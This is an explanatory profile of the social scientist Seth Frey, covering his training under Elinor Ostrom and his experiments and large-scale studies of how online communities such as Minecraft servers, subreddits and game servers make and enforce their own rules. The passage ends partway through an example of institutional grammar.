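# Seth Frey: from cognitive science to the governance of online communities and AI

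## Training and appointments, 2004 to 2026

Seth Frey is a cognitive scientist and computational social scientist who studies how groups govern themselves, mostly online. He is an associate professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, and a research director at Metagov, a group that studies online self-governance and builds tools for it. He usually studies small communities whose members write their own rules: game servers, discussion forums, and open-source software projects.

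Frey's work on AI is recent. According to his 2026 curriculum vitae, he spoke on the commons approach to online self-governance at the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group, in February 2024. A year later he and four colleagues published a paper on risk assessment and disclosure in open-source AI, and in 2026 the Mozilla Foundation gave him $50,000 through its incubator for projects on democracy and AI. His research is relevant to AI governance partly because volunteers in communities of the kind he studies maintain a good deal of AI software. Also, anyone who wants the public to have a say over AI needs to know whether amateurs can make rules together and keep to them, which Frey has spent years measuring. In the outline of a podcast interview, the hosts of Governance Futures' *Scaling Local* (2025) summarised his view of AI's role in self-governance as "developmental, not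 managerial", meaning that AI should help train people to govern.

### The commons and Elinor Ostrom

A volunteer-run game server illustrates most of the ideas behind Frey's work. A few friends rent a machine, install a game such as Minecraft, in which players build with blocks, and let strangers join. The machine has limited computing power, so when too many players run elaborate contraptions at once, the game slows down for everybody. The server's capacity is a commons, or common-pool resource, which is a shared resource that is hard to keep people from using and that heavy use can exhaust, as fishing can exhaust a fishery.

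Someone also has to pay the hosting bill and repair what vandals break. Each player gains by leaving that work to others, though all do better if everyone contributes. A server has several of these collective action problems at once. On his website, Frey lists fostering activity, building trust, managing vandals and paying for bandwidth, and he points out that amateurs must solve these problems while dealing with users who are anonymous and often immature.

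They come up with what social scientists call an institution, the rules, roles and norms, written or unwritten, by which a group runs itself. These include a cap on contraptions, a moderator's power to ban, and a habit of asking before borrowing another player's tools. Self-governance means that the group's own members make, change and enforce such rules, so a server whose owner decides everything has an institution but very little self-governance.

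Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, did the most to establish that groups can manage a commons in this way. The conventional view was that people will ruin a resource they hold in common unless a central authority regulates it or someone takes private ownership. Ostrom drew on many studies of user-managed fish stocks, pastures, woods, lakes and groundwater basins. The prize committee, in a statement reprinted in UBC's *RIP Elinor Ostrom*, said the outcomes were "more often than not, better than predicted by standard theories" and that users often developed sophisticated ways of making decisions and enforcing rules. *The Ostrom Nobel* (Farrell, 2009) describes her subject as how people find their own solutions to commons problems if they have enough room to do so.

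In *Guest Introduction*, Ostrom (2011) rejected as too narrow a model in which people seek only their own private good and therefore cooperate only when paid or compelled. But she also warned against the opposite assumption, that people who trust one another and discuss common goals will always act together. She argued that simple predictions become difficult once people have several motives. Which groups succeed, and under what rules, is then an empirical question, and Frey later studied it in online communities.

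Ostrom also argued for systems she called polycentric, in which many centres of authority operate at different scales. Her example was policing, where her colleagues at Indiana studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that a polycentric arrangement worked best. A whole region could share a dispatch office or a crime laboratory cheaply, while officers patrolling a community of 25,000 to 50,000 people got to know the place much better. She and her husband, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, built a research centre at Indiana around this idea. According to Ostrom Workshop's *The Ostroms & Our History*, they had taken up carpentry while building their home near Bloomington, and a real workshop inspired the centre's name. Frey is now one of its faculty affiliates.

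### Berkeley, NECSI and Indiana

Frey earned a bachelor's degree in cognitive science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2004. In his CV, he dates the start of his scientific career to 2006, with the entry "Fired by Buddhists; scientific career begins". From 2006 to 2008 he was a student at the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), on a two-year fellowship from its advanced training programme. Complex-systems research is the study of patterns that arise from many interacting parts without anyone planning them, such as traffic jams and market bubbles. His earliest listed paper, written with a co-author for a 2009 conference on artificial life, is in this field and is about networks of simple on-off switches.

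He then went to Indiana University in Bloomington, where he earned a PhD in Cognitive Science and Informatics in 2013. Informatics, the computational half of the degree, included a concentration in complex systems. In a curriculum vitae posted in 2024, Frey describes the focus of his doctorate as the cognitive science of strategic reasoning, meaning how people choose when the result depends on what others choose.

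The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded his traineeship in the dynamics of brain, body and environment from 2010 to 2013 through IGERT, a scheme for interdisciplinary graduate training. IGERT's *Cyclic attractors and flocking behavior in games* reported on his experiments with group reasoning, which contributed to his dissertation. He spent the summer of 2011 at Hokkaido University in Japan on American and Japanese fellowships, and in 2012 attended the Complex Systems Summer School at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. A fellowship from a NASA-backed consortium in Indiana provided a further year of funding in 2012. The university's cognitive science programme gave his dissertation its outstanding-dissertation award in 2014.

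Frey's doctoral committee had five members. Robert Goldstone, a cognitive scientist, studied how people perceive and learn concepts and how groups of people behave. He and Frey later published several papers together, including *Cognitive mechanisms for human flocking dynamics* (2018). Peter Todd studied the simple rules of thumb that people and animals use to make decisions with little information. Jerome Busemeyer built mathematical models of how people reach decisions over time. Johan Bollen, from informatics, analysed large bodies of online data, including social media posts, which he used to measure public mood. The fifth member, Ostrom, was the only one who mainly studied institutions.

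Ostrom served on Frey's doctoral committee but died on 12 June 2012, as Common Dreams' *Commons Champion Elinor Ostrom* (2012) reported, before he received his degree in 2013. Her part in his training is well attested, since he was already describing himself in print as her student in May 2011. That description also names Goldstone, Todd and Bollen but not Busemeyer, who may have joined later. It is less certain how far Ostrom shaped the dissertation, because its stated focus was reasoning and the commons became prominent in Frey's published work only afterwards.

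### Housing cooperatives

Frey also learned about governance by living in cooperatives and helping to run them, beginning before his time in Indiana. The description of Metacast's January 2022 podcast *Seth Frey on Self-Governed Youth Communities* mentions his history in the Berkeley Student Cooperatives, a system of student houses, and his experience of communities with 4 to 400 members. In Bloomington he co-founded Bloomington Cooperative Living, a group of member-owned houses, and served on its board from 2008 to 2013. He was also on the board of NASCO, an association of student cooperatives, from 2010 to 2013. A 2011 biography places him on the board of NASCO Development Services, so he may have held two seats or described one seat in two ways.

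Frey himself connected the cooperatives to the research while he was still a student. In May 2011 he edited a special issue on the Ostroms' workshop for the newsletter of Grassroots Economic Organizing, a publication for the cooperative movement. Ostrom wrote the guest introduction. In *There is a science of collective action*, Frey (2011) told the movement's organisers that researchers now had something useful to offer them, and called himself "one small strut in this small bridge" between the science and the practice of community.

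His examples in that letter came from kitchens and bathrooms. Everyone in a shared house has to eat and gains by sharing the shopping and cooking, but he had seen arrangements ranging from full meal programmes to almost no sharing. Houses kept their kitchens clean through strong norms or through elaborate rewards and penalties. Frey used these cases to explain what Ostrom's circle called institutional diversity, the idea that a social problem has more than one workable solution and that the right one depends on local detail. Some co-ops had solved their food problems by setting up small markets inside the house, and he therefore thought a cooperative movement suspicious of markets should admit that a market is sometimes the better tool. He had also watched anarchists and conservative Republicans agree easily that everyone should clean the bathroom and one person should stock it.

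This is good evidence that by 2011 Frey saw cooperative life and the study of governance as one subject. It is weaker evidence that cooperatives led him to online communities, which he does not mention in the letter. That link rests on the order of events and on a resemblance between the two settings, since inexperienced people are in charge of a shared resource both in a student house and on a game server. Frey has continued to work on cooperatives. In 2024 he co-founded the Commoning Standard, a behavioural standard for cooperative leadership, and since 2025 he has taught a Davis course on shared management.

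### Zurich, Dartmouth and Davis

After his doctorate, Frey worked from 2013 to 2015 at Disney Research Zurich, a laboratory within Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs the company's theme parks. His work there on online games and young people's chat gave him his first large supply of data on designed communities. His CV lists the job as a postdoctoral post, as does IGERT's *Herding dynamics in human reasoning in groups*, which gives a planned starting date of 1 September 2013. His departmental page at UC Davis describes him as a "behavioral economist" at Disney. The dates and employer match, so this is almost certainly the same job, with "postdoctoral researcher" as the formal position and "behavioral economist" as the kind of work. In 2015 he also taught a course on social modelling and mechanism design at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology. Mechanism design is the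 branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

From 2015 to 2018 he held a postdoctoral fellowship at Dartmouth College's Neukom Institute for Computational Science in New Hampshire. His CV also lists him as an assistant professor at Davis from 2017, about a year before the fellowship ended. He lists Dartmouth courses into 2018 and no Davis courses before that year, and his affiliations with other Davis programmes also begin in 2018. Most likely, the Davis appointment dates from 2017 and he finished the fellowship before taking up full duties in California, though he does not spell this out.

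UC Davis promoted him to associate professor in 2023. The university's computer science and cognitive science pages still list him as an assistant professor, but the department that employs him gives the higher rank, as does DWeb Camp's *Seth Frey*, his speaker biography for a 2026 gathering on decentralised technology. His 2024 CV lists him as an associate professor in the cognitive science programme from 2018, five years before the promotion, probably because he updated the title but not the starting date.

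He is based in a computational communication lab at Davis and also belongs to the graduate groups in computer science, psychology and animal behaviour. Outside the university, he is affiliated with Metagov, the Ostrom Workshop and a Syracuse University research initiative on institutional grammar. Sue Crawford and Ostrom devised institutional grammar to split a written rule into parts, such as who may or must do what, and when.

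### "Science of Anarchy" and "Counter-Earth"

An undergraduate course that Frey taught at Dartmouth in 2017 and 2018 shows his later research programme taking shape. He lists it as "Science of Anarchy", but the college's catalogue, which names him as instructor, gives the same course number the title *QSS 30.07 Simulating Social Systems*. According to the catalogue description, students learned agent-based modelling, in which a programmer gives many simulated individuals a few simple rules, runs the simulation and observes how the group behaves. The course was about spontaneous social order. "Anarchy" here seems to have meant order without anyone in command, which is the complex-systems idea from his NECSI years applied to society.

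The other was a workshop, "The Science of Counter-Earth", which he organised in Hanover, New Hampshire, from 12 to 15 May 2017 with money from the Neukom Institute. Its name comes from a thought experiment in which a researcher copies the Earth millions of times, alters each copy slightly and replays history, so that questions about which laws or customs work become scientific ones. Frey holds that something close to this is already possible, because companies and hobbyists keep producing near-identical small societies. The announcement, Dartmouth's *Retreat on multiply instantiated institutions*, used that term for social systems that people have engineered from a common template, that exist in large numbers, and that generate enough data for quantitative comparison. They include theme parks such as Disney World, which Frey likes to describe as a city of 40,000 people whose citizens all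 get amnesia once a week, as well as game servers, wikis and sports leagues.

Game servers appeal to researchers who study institutions because thousands of them run the same game, with the same physics and basic tools, under different rules. This makes it easier to see what a particular rule does than it is with countries, which number only about two hundred and differ in language, wealth, climate and history all at once.

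Frey's purpose in this work was civic as well as scientific. "I aim to foster democracy through the internet, one chat room at a time," he said in the UC Davis article *What Gamers and Redditors Can Teach Us About Democracy*, about a $460,000 NSF grant that he and colleagues at three other universities had won to study how groups create and enforce rules. Five years after that grant, Frey's *Online communities as model systems for commons governance* (2024) argued that the best citizens of a large democracy are people who have already built and broken a few small ones. On that view, a failed server can still do some good because its founders have learned something about running a group.

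The comparison has a weakness that a true Counter-Earth would not. Founders choose their game servers' rules, often in response to trouble, rather than assigning them at random. If a server has many rules and many loyal players, the rules may have helped it succeed, or its success may have led its founders to add them. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the rules and decides who plays under which. Frey had begun with such experiments at Indiana.

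## Laboratory experiments and models of group behaviour

In his doctoral experiments, Frey studied how people behave when they have to guess what others will guess. Drivers do this when they look for a quiet road that other drivers haven't thought of, and traders do it when they buy a share only because they expect others to want it. This guessing, which researchers call iterated reasoning, can go several steps deep (what I expect you to do, what you expect me to expect). Frey and Robert Goldstone, a member of his doctoral committee, had small groups play simple number games on networked computers and recorded how each group as a whole behaved over many rounds.

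Economists generally expected the group to end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games* (2015) points out that this concept, like several others in game theory, already assumes that people can reason a few steps into one another's thinking. The economist Reinhard Selten had also proved that, in a large class of games with slow learners, adding such reasoning makes every equilibrium stable, so a group that moves slightly away from one returns to it. On this view, players who reason more deeply about one another should make the group's behaviour more stable.

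### The Mod Game

Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, tested that view with the Mod Game, an enlarged version of Rock-Paper-Scissors. Each player picks a number from 1 to 24, shown in a circle on the screen. A player earns one point for every other player whose number is exactly one lower, and 1 counts as one above 24, so every number has another that beats it. Players don't lose points when others score.

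Suppose five players pick 7, 8, 8, 9 and 15. Each player on 8 beats the 7 and earns one point. The player on 9 beats both 8s and earns two points, while the players on 7 and 15 earn nothing. Everyone then sees all the choices, and a new round begins. If the player on 15 thinks the others will stay put, she should pick 9 to beat the two 8s. If she thinks they will all work this out and pick 9, she should pick 10. If she thinks they will reason one step further and pick 10, she should pick 11.

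For the group sizes in the study, the only equilibrium is for every player to pick each of the 24 numbers with equal probability. The large circle was meant to make it easier to measure how many steps ahead players think. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who thinks three steps ahead returns to her original choice, so an observer cannot distinguish her from someone who has not thought ahead at all.

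In 2011, 123 psychology undergraduates at Indiana played the game in 22 sessions, in groups of two to ten. They played 200 rounds and had six seconds for each choice. In 12 of the sessions, Frey and Goldstone reversed the rule and rewarded players for being one below someone else, to check that the rule itself was causing the behaviour they observed.

The students' choices clustered, they earned more than random players would have, and most groups moved around the circle in the direction the rule rewarded, by an average of 4.7 numbers a round. The average jump grew by 1.7 numbers over the 200 rounds. A player's last choice also helped predict their next, which would not happen if they drew afresh each round from a fixed mixture of numbers, even a lopsided one. This rules out random play and every other account in which the group settles on a fixed pattern of choices. Frey and Goldstone concluded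 that iterated reasoning can keep a group circling the equilibrium without bringing it closer, and that similar cycles may be a normal feature of markets and other social systems.

The cycling is well established, but the explanation in terms of reasoning is less so. Frey and Goldstone counted two numbers on the circle as one step of thought, so a jump of 4.7 numbers became 2.35 steps, within the range of zero to three found in other experiments. If they had counted one number per step, the same jumps would have implied four or five steps, which is a lot of reasoning for six seconds. They accepted that players may have used a shortcut, such as jumping about as far as everybody else, while still picturing their opponents as trying to stay one step ahead. A few groups did not fit the pattern. Two looked almost random, and another kept speeding up until it was cycling in the opposite direction.

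Motivation was also a problem. The average player earned only $1.33, and eight people repeated the same number for 25 rounds or more. Frey and Goldstone discarded those people's sessions, but the main results held when they included all 167 original participants. Boredom could explain sloppy play, but it less easily explains why groups reached a pattern that paid better than the equilibrium.

### Flocking and poker

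The cycles might have been specific to one circular game, so in their 2018 paper on flocking, which came out of Frey's dissertation, Frey and Goldstone looked for the same behaviour in three games that have little in common mathematically. They defined a flock as a group whose members converge on both their position and how far they move each round, as birds do.

The first game was the Mod Game again, with 83 new players in 28 groups. The second, the Runway Game, used the same scoring on an endless line of numbers and had no equilibrium. Frey and Goldstone ran it with 59 players and then with 133 students, for whom they added an option that gave the game an equilibrium. For the third, they reanalysed two older studies of the Beauty Contest, in which each player guesses a number up to 100 and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average guess. A player who expects an average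 of 50 should guess 33, and one who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to zero, the equilibrium.

Flocks formed in all three games. In the Runway Game, the players climbed the number line together, typically three numbers at a time, and intentionally chose the added equilibrium in fewer than 1% of rounds. Flocking was weaker in versions where one player's gain was another's loss.

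Players in the same group jumped similar distances, but the distances differed a good deal between groups. The similarity vanished when Frey and Goldstone reshuffled the players into imaginary groups on the computer. They argued that each group had developed an unspoken norm about how deeply its members should think. This is probably the finding closest to Frey's later interests, because it explains an apparent limit of the individual mind as a custom of the group. Two of the data sets lacked evidence for such a norm, one of which had only four rounds in which a norm could form.

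Poker players face a similar problem, with real money and hidden cards. A player who ignores an opponent's bets misses useful information, but one who responds to them in a regular way becomes predictable. In *Cognitive information encryption in the expert management of strategic uncertainty*, Frey, Williams and Albino (2016) examined how good players handle this problem. The journal *Cognitive Science* published the study in 2018 under a different title. Dominic Albino had played poker professionally. The three analysed 1.75 million two-player hands of No-Limit Texas Hold'em, played online over about three weeks in 2009, and compared "sharks", the 10 to 15% of players who made money, with "fish", the worse-performing half of the rest.

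They asked how well one could predict a player's bet from two sources, her private cards and her opponent's bets. Their method splits the total into four parts:

total information = cards alone + opponent's bets alone + what either source gives + what only the two together give

The last part is called synergy. For example, a player might raise with a strong hand after a small bet or a weak hand after a large one, and otherwise fold. If strong and weak hands are equally common, an opponent who sees only the bets can't predict her moves, but someone who also sees her cards can predict every one.

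Sharks and fish did not differ in total information, but more of it was synergy for sharks, and more came from the opponent's bets alone for fish. Frey and colleagues compared the shark's cards to the private key in an encryption system, because without them an opponent cannot reconstruct how the shark used the public information. They acknowledged that this concealment might be an unintended by-product of thinking harder.

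Like the founders of game servers, these players made their own choices, so the study cannot show that this way of betting made sharks profitable. The cards were also unknown in most hands, since players reveal them only at the end and often not even then. When Frey and colleagues repeated the analysis on hands that ended with the cards revealed, they found the same difference in synergy.

### Changing the rules of the game

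None of these players could change the rules of their game, but members of a housing cooperative or a game server can change theirs. Frey studied this kind of change with Curtis Atkisson, an anthropologist at UC Davis. In *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* (2020), they treated a very simple game as a toy institution and a change of rules as a step from one game to a similar one.

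Their games have two players with two options each, which makes four possible outcomes. Each player ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), which gives 144 different games. Two games are neighbours if swapping two adjacent ranks for one player turns one game into the other. In the table below, the first number in each pair is A's rank and the second is B's.

| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Win–win | A's shortcut |
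|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Equilibrium | both defect | both cooperate, or both defect | both cooperate | A defects, B cooperates |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with their second-worst outcome. Two payoff swaps, one for each player, turn it into the Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is now the best outcome for both, but neither wants to cooperate alone, so both may still defect. One more swap makes one player, A, willing to cooperate whatever the other player, B, does. B's best reply is to cooperate too, so both cooperate.

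Frey and Atkisson used this route to illustrate how a game can evolve. The last column shows a quicker route for a purely selfish A, who only needs to swap B's two lowest ranks, for instance by making a fight more harmful to B. B would then rather give in than fight, so A gets the best outcome and B the second-worst.

The model's simulated players are selfish in this way. Whoever earns more in the first, randomly chosen game controls every later change of rules, and ties are settled at random. That player wants a game with one predictable equilibrium that delivers his or her own top outcome, and does not care what the other player gets. The process stops at what Frey and Atkisson call an attractor, a game with no neighbour that the player in charge would prefer. Of the 144 games, 54 are attractors, including those in the last two columns of the table. Selfish rule-making doubles the share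 of win–win games, in which both players have the same top outcome, from a quarter of all the games to half of the attractors.

This follows from counting the possible combinations of ranks. At an equilibrium B must also be choosing well, so B's outcome there must rank higher than the one B's other option would give. A rank of 4 is higher than three others, 3 is higher than two, and 2 is higher than one. That makes six possible combinations, and B gets a 4 in three of them.

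When two players face four possible outcomes, the chance that they share a favourite is one in four, but when six players face 64 outcomes, the chance that they all do is less than one in a billion. Frey and Atkisson found that the advantage in fairness quickly became negligible as groups grew, and suggested that this might help explain why pairs are such a common unit of social life.

The result also depends on what the players want. In a preprint with the same title, Frey and Atkisson (2019) tried two other kinds of player. Those who liked to widen the gap between themselves and the other player ended up with no win–win games, and those who preferred a larger joint payoff ended up with only win–win games. The model therefore shows that selfish people could arrive at fair rules without intending to, but not how often they do.

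Both versions of the paper proposed a test in which two people play a random game and one of its neighbours, then choose which to play again. Frey was still speaking about people's preferences between institutions in July 2026. He has also worked with other colleagues on joining small games into larger institutions.

### Paying people to rate ferries

Ofer Tchernichovski, a psychologist at Hunter College in New York, later ran an experiment with Frey, Nori Jacoby of the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics and the Princeton sociologist Dalton Conley. They changed one rule for real participants and measured the effect. Online ratings are a collective action problem too, because most people read them without writing any. *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas* (Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the people who volunteer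 ratings are the ones who give useful ratings.

Participants collected coins on virtual islands and travelled between them by ferry. The experimenters later exchanged the coins for money. Some of the nine types of ferry were much faster than others, which left more time for collecting coins. In each round, a player chose between two ferries. Players who had joined a "ferry club" saw the average ratings of earlier passengers and could add their own or decline without penalty. In half of the rounds, players earned a bonus for leaving a rating, whatever score they gave. Some had the bonus in the first half and others in the second. A simpler version replaced the ferries with levers that paid out coins.

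The team recruited 1,281 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed data from the 721 who finished and did not appear to be bots. Most of the others dropped out because the game did not run in their browsers.

| | Ferry game | Lever game |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds rated without the bonus | 35% | 37% |
| Rounds rated with the bonus | 70% | 51% |
| Accuracy of people who rated more when paid | 0.44 | 0.65 |
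| Accuracy of everyone else | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Accuracy is R², the share of the variation in a person's ratings that matches the real quality of the ferry or lever, so a perfect rater would score 1. The figures cover only people who gave enough ratings for their accuracy to be measured. In a simulation built from the real ferry ratings, a traveller relying on the posted scores needed about 80 rounds to get halfway to working out which ferries were better when raters had been paid, and more than 500 when they had not.

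By switching the bonus on and off, the experimenters showed that it caused the extra ratings. The bonus changed the mix of people whose ratings counted. It did not make individuals more careful, since the people who responded to it were about equally accurate with and without it.

It is less certain why the reluctant raters were more accurate, since nobody can assign people to be free riders. Tchernichovski and colleagues think the keen raters were too generous. In the ferry game, people's average ratings accounted for 27% of the variation in their accuracy, while their skill at estimating the number of matches in a picture accounted for about 1%. People who scored higher on an altruism questionnaire were also less accurate, but they filled it in after playing, so the game may have influenced their answers.

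In UC Davis' *People Who Contribute Least in Crowdsourcing Can Do the Most*, Frey suggested that rewards on sites like Amazon and Yelp would bring in more ratings and more accurate ones. That is plausible, but it goes beyond the experiment. Restaurants have no true number of stars comparable to a ferry's true speed, and no ferry company was trying to buy good reviews. Tchernichovski and colleagues also could not rule out that payment would eventually discourage the volunteers.

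The players arrived and left separately, took part in a single session, and had no say over the bonus. Members of a wiki or a game server may deal with one another for years, and they can quarrel, leave or rewrite their rules. Field data would be needed to tell whether a lasting community would respond in the same way, and Frey had started to collect such data at Disney.

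## Large-scale studies of games, forums and open-source projects

At Disney Research Zurich, Frey studied how people treated one another in company-run online spaces. His main collaborators were Robert Sumner, a computer scientist, and Maarten Bos, a behavioural scientist. In a study published in 2018, the three and two other researchers traced how a positive or negative message in young people's chat affected the messages that followed.

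Companies that host children's chat have to keep it safe, but reading every message intrudes on the children's privacy. In a 2017 paper on "blind" content moderation, Frey, Bos and Sumner argued that a system can sometimes moderate messages without being able to read them, because offensive material leaves statistical traces in how people behave.

Disney set the rules of its own services, so studying them could reveal little about self-governance. Minecraft was more promising because players ran many of the servers. In Zurich, Frey joined a group that built HeapCraft, a set of tools for exploring and influencing how Minecraft players behave. The group also looked for ways to measure and predict how players collaborate. It published this work in 2015. By then Frey was already collecting data for a study that compared whole servers.

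Frey calls online communities "model systems" for the governance of a commons. Biologists use the term for organisms such as fruit flies, which they study because they are cheap, plentiful and short-lived. Minecraft servers have the same advantages. In *Bringing big data to the science of community*, Frey put a server's typical lifespan at nine weeks, which is short enough for a researcher to watch thousands of servers from beginning to end. Software also records which rules each server has and which players come back.

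### The Minecraft study

In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2019), Frey and Sumner tested two explanations of why simple groups develop elaborate governments. One is that rules pile up by accident or as a few people entrench their power. The other, from Ostrom's circle, is that communities add rules because they have more problems to solve. Both predict that larger servers will have more rules, but only the second predicts that servers with more rules will keep their players better.

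Frey and Sumner's program contacted 370,000 servers several times a day from November 2014 to November 2016. They excluded about 220,000 that were disconnected, 70,000 that didn't last a month and 75,000 that didn't report enough about their governance. They also left out large professional servers, which exist to make money. This left 5,216 servers, about 1.4% of those contacted. Because the sample excludes servers that didn't last a month, the study provides little evidence about the first few weeks, when many servers fail.

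Frey and Sumner read each server's rules from its plugins, small programs that an administrator installs to change how the game works. For example, Lockette creates private property by letting players lock their chests, and LogBlock keeps a public history of every block, so players can see who knocked down a wall. Plugins come from a shared catalogue, where their authors label them by category. Frey and Sumner used these labels to identify governance plugins and sort them into four types: administrator control, communication, information and exchange. They also recorded which problem each plugin addressed: bad behaviour, the server's limited capacity or managing goods inside the game.

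They measured a server's success by the size of its core group, the players who returned at least once a week for four weeks in a row. They compared this with the maximum number of players the administrator allowed on at once, which they took as the intended size of the community, so a core group of four would be a success on a server with room for four but would fall short on one with room for 100.

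The median server had room for six players and a core group of one. Only 35% of administrators recruited anyone else into their core group, and fewer than 5% built a core group of more than four people. Frey's informal statement that 19 out of 20 servers fail seems to count only that last group as successes.

| Feature of the server's rules | More common on larger servers? | Associated with a larger core group? |
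|---|---|---|
| Number of governance plugins | Yes | Yes, increasingly with server size |
| Plugins that manage the machine's capacity | Yes | Yes, increasingly with server size |
| Plugins that manage bad behaviour | Yes | No |
| Plugins that empower the administrator | Yes | No |

The table uses Frey and Sumner's strict threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.001. Larger servers also did better when their rules covered more kinds of problem, but this result disappeared when the model included the number of plugins and the other measures. The most reliable finding is therefore that larger servers with more governance plugins kept more regular players, which fits Ostrom's explanation better than the alternative.

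Small servers showed no such pattern. Frey told UC Davis that a major surprise was "the diversity of systems that prove viable", and in his own account he suggested that a community of four could run on "consensus or dice". The absence of a correlation is fairly weak evidence for that, because core groups on small servers hardly differ in size, which leaves little variation for differences in rules to explain.

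Frey and Sumner interpreted their results as causal, arguing that a server cannot keep a large core group unless it has already solved its resource problems. They conceded that causation could run the other way, or that a charismatic leader could produce both the rules and the core group.

### More power for administrators

Larger servers had more plugins that strengthened the administrator, who by default already controlled everything. This result was awkward for Frey, who hopes the internet will teach people democracy. Frey has written that large communities do best when they empower their sole administrator, but the 2019 data support a narrower claim. Among servers with a core group of at least two, those built for more players had more of these plugins, but the plugins did not predict the size of the core group.

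A follow-up provided better evidence. Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution in Online Communities*, used about 14,000 servers from the same data collection. Qiankun Zhong was one of Frey's doctoral students, and Martin Hilbert is a colleague at Davis. They borrowed the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

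change in average = covariance of growth with the trait + all other change

Suppose two servers have ten players each. Administrative plugins make up 80% of the rules on one and 40% on the other, so the average across players is 60%. If the first server grows to 15 players and the second shrinks to five, the average rises to 70%, even though neither server has changed its rules. The covariance term measures this change. If both administrators then remove some of these plugins, the second term measures the resulting change in the average.

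Zhong and colleagues found that larger shares of administrative and informational rules were each associated with growth in membership, but found no such link for communication or economic rules. Other forces, which might include imitation or administrators' own tastes, reduced the share of administrative rules. The estimates come from only 23 points in time, and a covariance cannot show whether the rules caused the growth.

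Frey and Sumner's explanation was that players can "vote with their feet". Players can easily move to another server and keep their identities and friendships, so an administrator who abuses power will soon have no players left. Frey and Sumner proposed that players choose servers with strong administrators because they value leadership, and cited the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that competition can force tyrants to govern as if they were benevolent. If this explanation is right, concentrated power does not necessarily mean that players prefer authoritarian rule.

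This is plausible for a game, though Frey and Sumner acknowledged that leaving a server is much easier than leaving a country. But they recorded what administrators installed and did not ask players what they wanted. The category is also broader than its name suggests. It includes GroupManager, which lets an administrator share work with a hierarchy of moderators, and WorldGuard, which can undo vandalism. Some of the apparent growth in personal power may therefore be growth in delegation and repair.

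### Similar rules, shared players

If players choose servers partly by their rules, servers with similar rules should come to share players. Zhong and Frey (2022) examined this in *Institutional similarity drives cultural similarity among online communities*, using data from 1,097 Minecraft servers over 18 weeks in 2016. They called two servers culturally similar if many people visited both in the same month. This measures culture indirectly, on the assumption that players carry habits and expectations from one server to another.

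For each pair of servers, they recorded whether the two had similar numbers of plugins of each type and whether they shared many players. They then looked at which similarity came first, and compared the results with what would happen if rules and membership changed independently.

| Change observed | Administrative rules | Informational rules |
|---|---|---|
| Similar rules, then more shared players | +14.6 points | +12.4 points |
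| Many shared players, then more similar rules | +6.8 points (not significant) | +3.1 points (not significant) |

The figures are percentage-point differences in probability from the independent case. Communication and economic rules had no effect in either direction. Zhong and Frey concluded that institutions shape culture more than the reverse, at least in Minecraft.

The estimates do not fully support that conclusion. For administrative rules, the two estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them could be due to chance. There was also some evidence of influence in the other direction, since pairs of servers that already shared both players and administrative rules were less likely than expected to drift apart in their rules. Zhong and Frey could not fully account for server size, and larger servers might share more players with others whatever their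 rules. The results also do not show that players seek out strong administrators, because two servers with few administrative plugins also count as similar.

### Three platforms compared

Minecraft might be a special case, so Frey, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Governing online goods*, also studied Reddit and the online fantasy game World of Warcraft. On Reddit, volunteer moderators run discussion forums called subreddits. The World of Warcraft servers in the study were ones that fans host without the publisher's permission.

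| | Minecraft | Reddit | World of Warcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities in the statistical models | 9,855 | 67,462 | 45 |
| Median number of rules | 7 plugins | 7 written rules | 81 written rules |
| Median age | 2 months | 30 months | 86 months |

Communities with more members or more active members generally had more rules. Older World of Warcraft servers also had more rules, but older subreddits had slightly fewer, perhaps because many of them kept their rules in an older format that the researchers didn't collect. These factors together explained only 7 to 17% of the variation in the number of rules, so a community's size is a weak predictor of how many rules it has.

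Frey and colleagues also sorted the written rules by how forceful they were. A strategy only describes an option, such as where to find the full rules. A norm says what people should or must do, such as never sharing account details. A requirement adds a consequence, such as a ban for using hacked software. Overall, 83.5% of the rules were norms, 8.0% were strategies and about 8.5% were requirements, which suggests that amateur rule-makers mostly tell people how to behave without threatening them. The mix was similar on all three platforms, though World of Warcraft servers may have relied more on punishment.

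Software trained on hand-labelled examples sorted the rules. The 17 labellers agreed poorly at first, so the researchers kept only the five whose labels were closest to the researchers' own. Agreement improved but remained below the usual standard. The software matched the human labels for forcefulness 88% of the time, but a program that called every rule a norm would have matched them about 83% of the time if the hand-labelled examples had the same mix of rules as the full collection.

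Frey and colleagues suggested that platforms resemble one another because their founders face similar problems and arrive at similar rules partly independently. Copying would produce the same pattern, for example when a new moderator borrows another forum's rules. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that organisations often become alike by copying or by responding to outside pressure.

### Turning written rules into data

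When Frey and his colleagues won their 2019 NSF grant, he told UC Davis that rules had long been among the hardest parts of an institution for scientists to study, because classifying them took so much manual work. Institutional grammar offers a standard way of doing that work. A rule of the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source projects, shows how it works. After a vote on a new member, a committee must email a notice to the foundation's board, then wait 72 hours before inviting that person. Split into parts, this becomes two rules:

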